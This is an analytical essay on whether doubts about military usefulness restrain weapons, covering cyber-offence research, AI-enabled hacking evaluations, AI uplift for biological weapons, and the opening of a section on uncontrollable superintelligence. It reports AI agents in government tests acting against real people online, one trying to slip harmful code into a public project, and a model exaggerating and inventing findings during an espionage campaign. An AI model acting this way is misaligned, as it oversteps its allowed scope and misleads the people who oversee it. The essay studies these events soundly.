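In a seminar at Oxford University, Neil Renic of the University of Hamburg's peace research institute distinguished between regulating a weapon before its first use, during early and limited use, and after long and widespread use. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, he argues that the best chance of controlling a weapon comes when people expect a battle-ready version soon. Before then the danger seems imaginary, and afterwards armies may not want to give the weapon up. Blinding lasers fit this pattern well,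 though one success is not much evidence for a general rule.

Early bans that fail can still be useful later. Lawyers drafted rules on air warfare in 1923 that no government adopted, but the League of Nations cited them when it condemned the bombing of cities in Spain and China in the 1930s. The rules did not protect anyone from the bombing of the Second World War, and governments did not agree on detailed rules about attacks from the air until 1977, 54 years after the first draft.

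### Weapons that left no record

All of these theories rely on the cases scholars know about, which are mostly weapons that somebody built, used or tried to ban. When engineers try an idea, find it useless and drop it, there is no campaign or treaty, and often no public record. The American and Soviet work on radiological weapons nearly disappeared from history this way.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that governments consider 50 useful and 50 useless new weapons, and quietly drop 40 of the useless ones. Campaigners then try to ban the remaining 60, and succeed with five of the ten useless weapons and ten of the 50 useful ones. A scholar who studies only these 60 will find that states gave up half of the useless weapons and a fifth of the useful ones. Because most of the banned weapons were useful, the scholar may conclude that campaigns matter more than utility. But if the quietly dropped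 weapons are counted too, states gave up 45 of the 50 useless weapons, or nine in ten.

So the published cases probably understate how often states give up weapons because they are useless. This only partly helps anyone who wants to use the utility argument, because in most of the missing cases the government's own engineers had told it that the weapon did not work, and nobody had to persuade it. The cases that become public are more often ones where officials disagreed, and in those the argument is harder to make.

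There is also a bias in the other direction, because states usually stop improving a weapon once they ban it. After 30 years it looks more primitive than it might have been, and people may then say that states gave it up because it was never much good. Historians could check this by looking at what officials thought before the ban, as they have done for Nixon's decision. But governments keep many of those files secret, and an official who called a weapon useless may just have wanted its budget for something else.

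## Cyber-offence: doubts about its value and the arrival of AI, 2012–2026

Scholars raised doubts about cyberattacks in public, whereas the first doubts about a weapon usually come from engineers, in secret, inside the government that is paying for it. Officials were warning of disaster at the time, and in October 2012 Leon Panetta, the American defence secretary, spoke of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor". In an article published that year, "Cyber War Will Not Take Place", the political scientist Thomas Rid argued that an act of war must be violent, be a means to an end and have a political purpose, and that no cyberattack had yet met all three conditions. He classed what hackers did for governments as sabotage, espionage or subversion, all of which are much older than computers.

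Rid's claim was partly about what counts as war. Stone, in *Cyber War Will Take Place*, answered that an attack can break things without killing anyone and still be an act of war. A government can decide whether to build up its hacking units without settling that question, but it needs to know what it would gain from them.

### What hacking can win

Gartzke (2013), another political scientist, argued in *The Myth of Cyberwar* that cyberattacks are a poor way to take something or make a rival give way, which are the reasons states fight. A government can parade its tanks without making them less effective, but if it shows a rival which weakness its hackers have found, the rival will fix it. Without some proof, the threat is hard to believe. Gartzke also pointed out that attackers who hide their identity can't easily make a victim give in, because the victim doesn't know whom to surrender to.

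The damage also tends to be temporary. Once engineers repair the computers, the balance of power returns to what it was, unless someone has used the interruption to seize something. Gartzke therefore expected cyberattacks to help mainly states that already had strong armed forces, whereas many people feared that cheap hacking would let small groups cripple rich countries. If Gartzke was right, powerful states have one less reason to hold back, because the weapon would not favour their weaker rivals.

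Lucas Kello thought this missed the point. In a passage quoted in Lindsay and Kello's *Correspondence*, he wrote that the "virtual weapon" was widening the range of harm states could do to one another between war and peace. A state might gain a good deal from hacking even if it never helped win a battle.

In his 2021 article *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer tested that possibility on five Russian operations against Ukraine. He argued that every such operation involves a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. Speed is how quickly the operation produces an effect once work starts. Intensity is how badly the attack hurts each victim and how many victims it reaches. Control is the attacker's command of the target system and of what happens to it. Hackers work in secret through machines that belong to someone else, so they have to learn how those machines behave. This takes time,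 and if they hurry, they make mistakes. If they target more machines, they are more likely to be noticed. An attacker can therefore do well on at most two of the three, and improving one usually worsens the others.

The clearest example is the attack on Ukraine's power supply on 23 December 2015. Hackers from a group known as Sandworm, which Maschmeyer attributes to Russian military intelligence, cut off electricity to 230,000 people after 19 months of preparation. Staff at the power companies switched to manual control and restored power within six hours, and the country lost about 0.015 per cent of a day's consumption. The hackers were lucky to achieve even this, because the companies had noticed the intrusion months earlier and done nothing about it.

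A year later the same group attacked Kyiv's power supply with a program that could in theory have permanently damaged equipment. The preparation took 31 months. A mistake by the hackers prevented that damage, and power returned after 75 minutes.

The second attack fits the theory less well than the first. Maschmeyer rates it the most severe of the five because of what the program could have done, but the attackers spent an extra year on it and achieved less. Either way, Russia gained almost nothing. It had taken Crimea in 2014 with soldiers and local proxies, and Maschmeyer found no sign that hacking contributed.

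Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objected that the verdict that cyber operations are of limited use ignored several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replied that cyber operations can serve many purposes but become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. According to a review in Lawfare, he went further in a later book, finding that hacking often works less well than older methods of subversion, such as planting agents, and sometimes carries a greater risk of escalation.

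Five operations by one country against one neighbour are a small sample, and it includes only operations that somebody discovered. Although useless weapons are often missing from the historical record, the record of hacking may instead be missing successes, because a spy who gets what he wants has good reason to leave no trace.

### Hacking in two wars

In *Invisible Digital Front*, Kostyuk and Zhukov (2017) used a much larger sample, covering 1,841 cyberattacks and 26,289 military operations in eastern Ukraine, and 682 cyberattacks and 9,282 acts of violence in the Syrian civil war. They counted each side's hacking and fighting day by day, then checked whether bursts of hacking by one side preceded changes in the other side's behaviour. If hacking forced an enemy to back off, the enemy's violence should have dropped soon afterwards.

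Hacking had little detectable effect on the fighting in Ukraine, although the two sides' armed forces clearly responded to each other. After 30 days, surges in government operations explained 12 per cent of the variation in rebel violence, and surges in rebel attacks explained 7 per cent of the variation in government operations. No kind of hacking explained more than 2 per cent. The two sides' hackers did not seem to respond even to each other. The results from Syria were similar, though Kostyuk and Zhukov were more cautious about them because so many other forces were fighting there.

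Most of the attacks in the study were minor, such as blocking or defacing websites, and Kostyuk and Zhukov looked only for short-term military effects. They also interviewed participants on the Ukrainian side and outside experts. Some doubted that Russia had seriously tried to influence the fighting by hacking. Ukraine's networks ran largely on Russian equipment and software, so Russia could already watch them, and a destructive attack might have ended that access. If so, the lack of damage partly reflects how much Russia valued the spying.

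Kostyuk and Zhukov compared hacking to aircraft in the First World War, which armies used for reconnaissance before they learned what else aircraft could do. They noted that strategic bombing arrived 25 years later "with devastating effect". They offered their result as an early benchmark and thought it might not last.

Doubts about the value of cyber-offence held up fairly well after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia's Invasion* (2022) lists ways in which hacking could help an army, such as disrupting radar so that its forces can approach unseen, but as the title indicates, hacking did not play a prominent part in the invasion. Anticoruptie.md's *Cyber Aspects of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict* cites the CyberPeace Institute, which had recorded more than 650 pro-Russian attacks by the middle of 2025, none of them decisive on the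 battlefield. Attackers did erase data on hundreds of Ukrainian government and financial systems. But an army that can hit a power station with a missile has less need to hack it, and missile damage takes much longer to repair.

### NotPetya

Sandworm lost control of the most destructive of the five operations that Maschmeyer studied. In June 2017 the group released NotPetya, which it had prepared in only six months. The program copied itself from one computer to the next and destroyed the data on each. One Ukrainian expert estimated that it disabled 500,000 computers in Ukraine alone, and it cut the country's output that year by about half a per cent. Maschmeyer thinks this was the only one of the five operations that measurably shifted the balance of power.

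It also reached organisations in 65 countries, including Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. Investigators concluded that its makers had underestimated how far it would spread. The American, British, Australian and Ukrainian governments publicly blamed Russia. The United States imposed sanctions on the heads of Russian military intelligence and later charged six of its officers. Ukraine kept moving closer to the European Union, the outcome Russia most wanted to prevent.

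Maschmeyer counts the sanctions and the spillover against the operation's value to Russia. A Russian official might answer that damage equal to half a per cent of an enemy's economy was a lot to get for six months' work and some sanctions, but would have found it harder to explain the harm to Rosneft, Russia's own state-controlled oil company.

Sandworm seems to have wanted more control over its next attack, BadRabbit, which it released that October. BadRabbit took twelve months to prepare, did reversible damage and did not spread by itself. It hit only about 200 targets, and Maschmeyer could find no benefit to Russia. He presents it as the controlled counterpart to NotPetya, yet 65 per cent of the victims were in Russia.

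Even a very carefully designed cyberattack can reach computers beyond its target. Developers apparently spent five years on Stuxnet, a program aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It still spread far beyond the plant, seemingly by accident, and a security firm in Belarus discovered it in 2010.

### What AI has added

All these judgements assume that people do the hacking. In September 2025 the American AI company Anthropic detected a spying operation in which it estimated that its model, Claude, did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded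 with a handful.

When used for spying, Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes made things up, so its operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Fourteen months later, Google reported the automated attack on a French target that it attributed to Russian-speaking hackers.

The best measurements of what the models can do come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests them before and after release. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model succeeded at 73 per cent of a set of expert-level tasks, none of which any model could do before April 2025. It was also the first to complete a simulated attack on a company network from start to finish, which it did in three of ten attempts. The simulation has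 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI also tracks the length of task that models can complete four times out of five, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over two years, the first rate would make the tasks eight times as long and the second about 34 times as long. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and did so well on the longest tasks that AISI could no longer measure the models' limits properly. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

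These early networks were easy targets because nobody was defending them and setting off an alarm carried no penalty, so AISI built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports on a simulation with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title solved it without human help in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes the network as an imitation of one at a company producing sensitive commercial research. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally restrict such use, so the public would not get the same results. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

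So it is no longer plausible to tell a government that autonomous cyber-offence will not work. The results also weaken Maschmeyer's case, at least on speed. Sandworm needed many months to learn how a power network operates, and an AI agent might well learn faster. His trade-off applies when everything else stays the same, but a big enough improvement in the attacker's tools could increase both speed and intensity.

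It is more doubtful that AI agents can be kept under control. In July 2026 AISI found that some of the agents it was testing had begun to act against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 test runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, but a human volunteer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, and had sometimes set them a task that they wrongly believed they could not solve within the rules. Still, a government running a secret operation would presumably also give its agents internet access and hard tasks, and would be badly embarrassed if they picked their own targets.

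AI has hardly changed Gartzke's objections, because they were never about technical skill. However fast the break-in, the victim still has to know whom to surrender to, and the attacker still has to exploit the confusion before engineers repair the damage. AISI tests whether a model can take over a network, but nobody has a comparable test of what a state would gain by doing so. AI might make a difference if it let an attacker strike hundreds of places at once and keep striking as the victims recovered, since the damage would then last, but no one has done this so far.

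### Spying and preparing for war

The argument that cyber-offence has little value is weakest for espionage. A campaign that gets into only a handful of its 30 targets would fail as an act of war, but a spy agency may need only one good source. When Anthropic uncovered the Chinese operation, it banned the accounts, told the victims and informed the authorities, which is a mild penalty by the standards of espionage. It is also hard to claim that hacking adds nothing to what a state already has, because missiles and tanks cannot copy a rival's files.

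States also hack to prepare for war. In February 2024 American security agencies warned that Chinese state hackers had got into the networks of critical infrastructure in the United States, apparently so that they could disrupt it in a crisis. Maschmeyer's findings that cyberattacks are too slow for emergencies may encourage this kind of early preparation. If a serious attack on a power network takes two years to prepare, a general who might want one during a war has to begin in peacetime.

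Governments have sometimes remained interested in cyberattacks despite disappointing results. The United States began using them against the Islamic State in 2016, but Kostyuk and Zhukov cite a 2017 New York Times report that there had been few tangible successes. The programme's critics had a good case about the Islamic State, but their case was much weaker for China or Russia, whose armed forces depend far more on computers.

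By 2026 AI had given people who wanted more offensive cyber capability a stronger case. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) urges the United States to "create and sustain cyber overmatch" and to speed up both attack and defence with AI agents. Booz Allen is a defence contractor and would profit from this, so its advice is not evidence of government policy. It makes a familiar argument from China's capabilities, citing the abilities of Chinese models and reports that suspected Chinese hackers used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country in August 2026. The American government is also watching those models. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July, is a joint American and British study of one of them.

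The forecast that cyberattacks will provoke a ruinous reaction has not come true so far. NotPetya led to sanctions and criminal charges, and the Chinese campaign led to closed accounts. A slower reaction is easier to see, in which each reported operation by one country gives the other country's hackers an argument for their own work, much as reports of Soviet missile defences once helped the American officials who wanted to overcome them.

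### Whether restraint would keep AI hacking from others

Other countries are pursuing AI for cyber-offence whether or not a rich country holds back. This is the flaw in the argument that a rich country should hold back because AI will help its poorer enemies more, since it has more computers to lose and AI makes skilled hacking cheaper. Lord St Vincent's complaint about underwater weapons had the same flaw.

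Open-weight models matter here because anyone can download them and run them privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in the summer of 2026. They hacked as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the Anthropic models used for comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as the others. Once a developer has published an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw it, and users can often remove its safeguards.

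AISI had not yet seen whether open models would keep up with the big jump that began with Mythos Preview. If they do, a country that refused to use AI for hacking would be giving up something criminals could download within the year. Its restraint might be sensible for other reasons, but it would do little to keep the capability from weaker rivals.

### Attacks that come back

The utility argument is much stronger against programs that spread by themselves, because a government that releases one can't be sure where it will stop. American and Chinese companies use much of the same software, so a program that cripples one country's firms is likely to harm some in the other. Unlike the claim that hacking doesn't work, this argument is supported by a real case, in which the attacker's own state oil company was among the victims.

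Better technology could weaken or strengthen this argument. The argument would be much weaker if an AI system could recognise its targets reliably, because an attacker might then be able to release something destructive and contain it. But an agent that looks for its own way round obstacles, like the ones in AISI's tests, might reach systems that its makers never considered, whereas a simple program like NotPetya could not decide to try something new. The 2026 tests give more reason to expect the second outcome, though AISI cautions that it saw only a small number of events under unusual conditions.

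The argument would not persuade everyone. A government whose economy uses few computers has less to fear from spillover, and a criminal gang may not care. Russia did not obviously suffer enough from NotPetya to regret it. The argument should appeal most to large, heavily computerised states such as the United States and China, which are also best able to build such weapons. It also requires less trust than most arms control, because a state that expects a self-spreading attack to reach its own computers has reason not to launch one, whether or not it can check what its rival is doing.

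### The same skill protects networks

A state that wanted to renounce AI hacking altogether would have no separate stock of weapons to destroy. Nixon could destroy the American stock of germ weapons and keep the defensive research, though the boundary between the two was hard to police. A model that can find a weakness in a network for an attacker can also find it for the people who want to repair it, which is why AISI describes the ability as dual-use. Anthropic made the same point when it explained why it keeps releasing models that spies have misused. It had relied heavily on Claude to analyse the evidence from the Chinese campaign.

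According to AISI, network defenders have already reported big advances in using recent models to find security flaws. Attackers exploit only a small share of publicly known flaws, but a longer public list could still give them more to use. The list also leaves out flaws that attackers have found and kept to themselves. But somebody can now fix the flaws on the public list, and without AI many of them might have stayed hidden until an attacker found them.

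A defence ministry that gave up such models would leave its networks open to rivals who had kept them. It could more easily accept a limit on how it used the models, such as a ban on releasing self-spreading programs that cannot be reliably stopped, or a requirement that a person approve each new target. Rivals would find it hard to check compliance with either rule, since hackers conceal what they do and a person's approval leaves no trace on the victim's computer. But a program that spreads around the world is difficult to hide, and within eight months of NotPetya several governments had said publicly who was responsible.

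## Whether AI changes the value of biological weapons, 2023–2026

Nixon's advisers accepted that biological weapons could kill but doubted that they were useful to the United States. AI refuted the claim that automated hacking would not work, but it cannot refute the advisers' argument just by making biological weapons easier to develop. It would have to change the reasons why a strong state saw so little use for them.

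### What AI leaves standing

In 1969 officials said that biological weapons were slow and unpredictable, and that the United States did not need them because it had nuclear weapons. The second argument does not depend on biology, so AI does not change it.

Having biological weapons has also become more politically damaging. In 1969 no treaty banned possession. The treaty that now does had 189 member states by December 2025, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A member can't announce that it has the weapons without admitting it has broken the treaty, so they are nearly useless for deterrence.

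The objections that biological weapons are slow and unpredictable are less secure, because they describe the biology of their time. But a government that hoped AI had overcome these problems would find this hard to confirm. *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham et al., 2026) summarises a March workshop at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. Participants noted that tests do not adequately simulate real use of biological weapons, and that little is known about how effective the weapons would be. A computer's prediction would not solve this problem, because a general would have to trust it before anyone had seen the weapon work in a war.

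The Covid-19 pandemic may have strengthened the objection that nobody can control a disease. In their October 2025 article *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, Cross and Carus argue that the pandemic's uncontrolled spread and economic damage probably made states even less interested in releasing anything contagious on a large scale.

AI could also make biological weapons less valuable by helping defenders. The Livermore participants thought it could help governments detect an attack, find out who was responsible and develop treatments quickly. Cross and Carus think these weapons still attract states mostly because a state can deny having used them, so better tracing would make them less attractive. But these are only possibilities so far. The workshop summary describes most of the necessary technology as available but not yet assembled into a working defence, and notes that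 the United States had recently wound down several of its biosecurity institutions.

### From planning exercises to the laboratory

In 2023 researchers began to measure how much AI would help someone carry out a biological attack by asking people to plan one. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, recruited 15 teams of three to play attackers. All the teams could use the internet, and in each of four scenarios two teams also had a chatbot, each a different one. In January 2024 RAND reported that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought it would go too far to conclude that language models do not increase the risk. The exercise had tested only whether people could write a plan, and with so few teams it could have missed a modest effect. Also in January 2024, OpenAI published a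 study with 100 participants, half of them biology experts, and found small gains that were not statistically significant.

Later studies used better models and more demanding tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) and colleagues at the company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had results from experts using only the internet for four of the sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

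AI helped much less when people had to do the work with their hands. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of this kind. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received training only in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, in how to use AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

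Only four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). This does not show that AI was useless, because so few people in either group succeeded that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from about a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

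Both groups of participants rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think that it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, makes it less certain that the real obstacle in the trial was practical skill, which nobody can get from a text. Some readers had taken the trial as proof of that. In one task, 56 people with AI had seemed to choose the right materials, but only 12 finished, a success rate of 21 per cent. The laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 of the 56 had been working from a sound plan, and the success rate among those 29 was 41 per cent. Many of the others failed before their manual skill mattered, partly because the models gave them bad advice.

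The reanalysis, published in November 2026, also found that newer models no longer made several of these mistakes. A new trial might therefore find more uplift. But the analysts compared the models' advice without testing new volunteers in a laboratory, so it remains uncertain how much the models of late 2026 would help a novice there.

None of these studies shows what AI would do for an experienced scientist in a well-funded government laboratory. The 2026 studies tested novices, and the experts in OpenAI's study worked only on written tasks. The studies also used general-purpose chatbots, whereas specialists can use AI systems built for biology. In August 2026 a Stanford team reported using one such system to design a virus that does not exist in nature (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*).

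### The safeguards of 2025

AI companies began to restrict access before anyone had demonstrated uplift in a laboratory. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, which it calls ASL-3, saying it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July with its ChatGPT agent, treating it as highly capable in biology without definite evidence that it was.

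In a later risk report, Anthropic lists protections for its ASL-3 models, including automatic filters during conversations, monitoring afterwards, limits on access, and security against theft of the model. The company later said tests had shown that its 2025 models could not yet give meaningful help with dangerous research. It added that its current models are more capable, and it has tightened its safeguards.

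Both companies acted because their models might be dangerous, without waiting for proof. This in effect put the burden of proof on anyone who thought the models were safe. Nixon's advisers had instead placed it on those who wanted a weapon, by asking whether the weapon was useful enough to keep.

### States that may still want the weapons

In its annual report on arms control compliance, published in April 2025, the US State Department (2025) says that Russia and North Korea have offensive biological weapons programmes and are violating the Biological Weapons Convention. According to the department, Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme and is modernising its old facilities. The department is less definite about Iran and China. It says that Iran has not given up its intention to do research for offensive purposes, and that Chinese military medical institutions have done work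 on toxins that raises concern. It adds that China is probably able to use publicly available AI tools for work related to biological weapons, but does not claim that China is doing so.

The evidence behind these judgements is mostly secret. Some of the Livermore participants were sceptical of the threat because so little public information supports it. Intelligence on biological weapons also has a poor record. The Allies overestimated the German programme in the Second World War, and American agencies badly underestimated the Soviet one.

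If the American assessment is right, a nuclear arsenal is evidently not enough to make a government lose interest in biological weapons. Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads, so by the reasoning of 1969 it should not need biological weapons at all. North Korea has far fewer, and the Livermore participants thought it would probably use biological weapons in a major war with South Korea to make up for its weaker forces. The 1969 argument works best for a state that also has strong conventional weapons and is not planning for its own survival.

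Cross and Carus still think that so few states have pursued biological weapons mainly because the weapons are not very useful. They count only about two dozen national programmes since 1900, most with fewer than 100 staff. The number running at the same time peaked at ten in the late 1970s and is at most four today, including Iran and China. Only Japan has used the weapons on a large scale, against China in the Second World War. They think the taboo matters less, because governments gladly sign treaties against weapons they do not want.

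Cross and Carus are replying to scholars who expect interest in biological weapons to revive. Malet has suggested that states may take them up for fear that rivals are doing so, and Yassif and colleagues that advances in biology and AI could make them more attractive. Cross and Carus answer that biology has advanced enormously without any matching rise in the number of programmes. They also find no evidence that any country has started a programme because Russia has, for about a decade, accused the United States of running a secret one.

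This case is reasonable, but it relies on a count of programmes that may be wrong. Cross and Carus themselves write that intelligence agencies are largely unable to detect small secret programmes, so a low number of known programmes is weak evidence that few exist. They also infer from the lack of use in war that states see little value in the weapons, but nobody has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and their owners value them highly. The Livermore summary is more cautious, saying that the near-absence of biological attacks "has no good explanation" and that the taboo may be stronger than people think.

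Cross and Carus also describe how programmes begin, and their account suggests that AI could revive state interest in biological weapons without making them more useful. Influential scientists persuaded several governments to start work with only vague ideas about its military purpose, and those running the programmes looked for one afterwards. In Moscow, Yuri Ovchinnikov won support for a larger programme with promises about what genetic engineering might do. An ambitious adviser could now make similar promises about AI, and his leaders might find it hard to tell whether he was right.

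In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases since the previous December in which people had used its models for research that could support biological weapons. In one case, it could tell that the work was meant for a military research institute. Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, quotes Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defence who had reviewed the report in advance, calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Weber's description goes further than Anthropic's conclusions. The company could not determine whether the research was hostile, and said that the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat.

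### Terrorists

Officials in 1969 were advising a government with nuclear weapons, and their reasons were not meant to apply to terrorists. Al-Qaeda's Ayman al-Zawahiri even saw the delay before an attack was noticed as an advantage.

Most terrorist groups seem to have a different reason to avoid biological weapons. The Livermore participants agreed that almost none intends to use them. A group with political aims wants attention, so it prefers attacks that are dramatic and easy to link to its cause. Explosives suit it better than disease, because people might not recognise an outbreak as an attack for some time, or know whom to blame. If this is right, AI will not make much difference to these groups, because it would help them do something they don't want to do.

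Apocalyptic groups are the exception, since some want to kill as many people as possible and have no political demands. The participants thought such groups were too few and too small to develop these weapons, and that AI can help but cannot replace all the other skills a group would need. Cross and Carus report that exhaustive efforts to find such groups today have failed.

The evidence on uplift matters most for people whom no argument about usefulness could persuade to forgo biological weapons. Lack of ability holds an apocalyptic group back, and AI might change that. A small average effect in a trial is therefore only partly reassuring, because a government has to worry about the rare group that is much more determined than a student volunteer, has more than eight weeks and perhaps includes a trained biologist.

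Specialists disagree about how big the danger is. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 national security experts in 2026, and 70 per cent thought AI meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would do so within two or three years. They were most worried about AI helping less-skilled groups and states. The Livermore participants were cautiously optimistic that the terrorist threat would remain fairly low. Both groups were giving opinions, but they would probably agree that the weaker the actor, the more AI could help it.

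### Why a strong state can afford restraint

If biological weapons are worth little to a strong state, it loses little by restricting AI that would help people make them. That help could be worth much more to a small enemy that has no other way to do great harm. Matthew Meselson used the same argument against cheap strategic weapons.

AI companies can keep their models from some of the people who want them, whereas giving up germ weapons could not stop other countries from making them. When a company with one of the best models blocks a user, that user has to settle for a worse model, at least for a time. This restraint does not depend on others following the example, and a government can want it without trusting its rivals.

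Weber wants only trusted researchers to have access to the most capable tools, and says it is imperative to deny them to Russian, Chinese and North Korean researchers. This restraint is easy for the United States to accept because it mainly restrains others. China could reasonably see it as an attempt to hold back its science, and the proposal would not affect models that Chinese companies make themselves.

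Many of those models are open-weight, so their makers cannot block anyone from using them. Jack Goldsmith, an AI governance specialist at the University of Technology Sydney, argues in a brief for the Pacific Forum that the United States and China both have an interest in managing the biological risks of open models together. The argument should appeal to China for the same reasons as to the United States. China has nuclear weapons, large conventional forces and crowded cities, so a weapon that mostly helps small groups is more of a danger to it than an asset. Its government also says it supports a complete ban on weapons of mass destruction.

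China has another interest, however, because Chinese companies gain users around the world by giving their models away. A restriction on open models would definitely lose them users, while the attack it is meant to prevent may never happen. The Chinese government could accept everything Meselson said about biological weapons and still decide that the protection was not worth the loss.

### Medicine and defence

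Governments would give up a lot by restricting AI in biology, because nobody can easily separate the dangerous knowledge from the useful kind. A Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon" (reported in Chivers, 2026, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*). Giving up germ weapons means losing only the weapons, but restricting AI in biology may also slow the search for new drugs, and patients would not know which treatments they had missed.

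Anthropic could not tell whether the scientists it blocked were preparing weapons or doing legitimate research, and it decided that missing a real threat would be worse than obstructing honest work. Some of those scientists may have been working on vaccines. Anthropic wants to reduce such mistakes by checking its users' identities and institutions, so that access depends less on how a question is worded.

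Vetted access would let medical and defensive research continue, much as Nixon kept the defensive laboratories when he closed the weapons programme. It would probably also cause the same suspicion that those laboratories did. An American military laboratory with special access to powerful biological AI might be working on vaccines, but a Russian or Chinese official would have no good way to check.

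The Livermore participants generally thought that new technologies, including AI, help American defences more than they help attackers. If so, a broad ban on AI in biology would be a mistake even on security grounds, but narrower limits could still make sense. A defender needs AI to work well for hospitals, drug companies and public laboratories, which is possible without giving every anonymous user the same access.

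In the United States such limits still depend on the companies. Bettelheim and Owens describe growing calls for the government to review new models itself instead of relying on voluntary consultations. Safeguards on Claude and ChatGPT do not cover specialised biological models, and researchers at several universities warn, according to Bettelheim and Owens, that developers often release these models without basic safety assessments.

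### Restraint before the danger exists

Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues for building several layers of defence before AI-enabled biological weapons become "undeniably advanced—or worse, demonstrably effective". This timing makes political sense because few officials will fight for a weapon while its usefulness is doubtful. Once it has worked, it is much harder to argue that it is not worth having.

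Scientists had already tried this kind of early restraint in a case that had little to do with AI. In December 2024, 38 of them published an appeal in the journal Science against creating "mirror life". Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. The scientists warned that mirror bacteria might spread widely because people, animals and plants could have little defence against them. They asked researchers not to make mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for the work, unless strong evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe.

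The warning was more credible because the group included people who had hoped to create mirror cells. Like officials who get bad news from their own trials, they were giving up something they had wanted. The warning relied on the claim that nobody, including whoever made them, could control mirror bacteria, rather than on whether they would be a good weapon. It therefore applied to a hostile government as much as to a university.

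Early restraint also required giving up little. The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so no company was selling them and no army had plans for them. Researchers could keep working with individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. Similarly, the ban on blinding lasers let armies keep the lasers they actually used.

AI in biology is harder to restrain in this way, because millions of people already use the models and drug companies depend on them. The mirror-life appeal is itself limited, because it does not bind anyone and rests on a prediction about an organism that does not exist. A government that doubted the prediction could not safely settle the question, because a conclusive test would require making the bacteria.

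## The argument that an uncontrollable AI gives its owner nothing, 2024–2026

The scientists who warned against mirror bacteria thought that nobody, including their makers, could control them. Since 2024 several writers have made a similar claim about superintelligence, and have concluded that a government racing to build it would defeat its own purpose. Critics of earlier weapons usually pointed to some weakness. Nixon's advisers thought germ weapons too slow, and Garwin and Bethe thought missile defences too easy to overcome. Critics of a race to superintelligence accept that superintelligence would be enormously powerful, and argue that this power would prevent its owner from keeping control of it.

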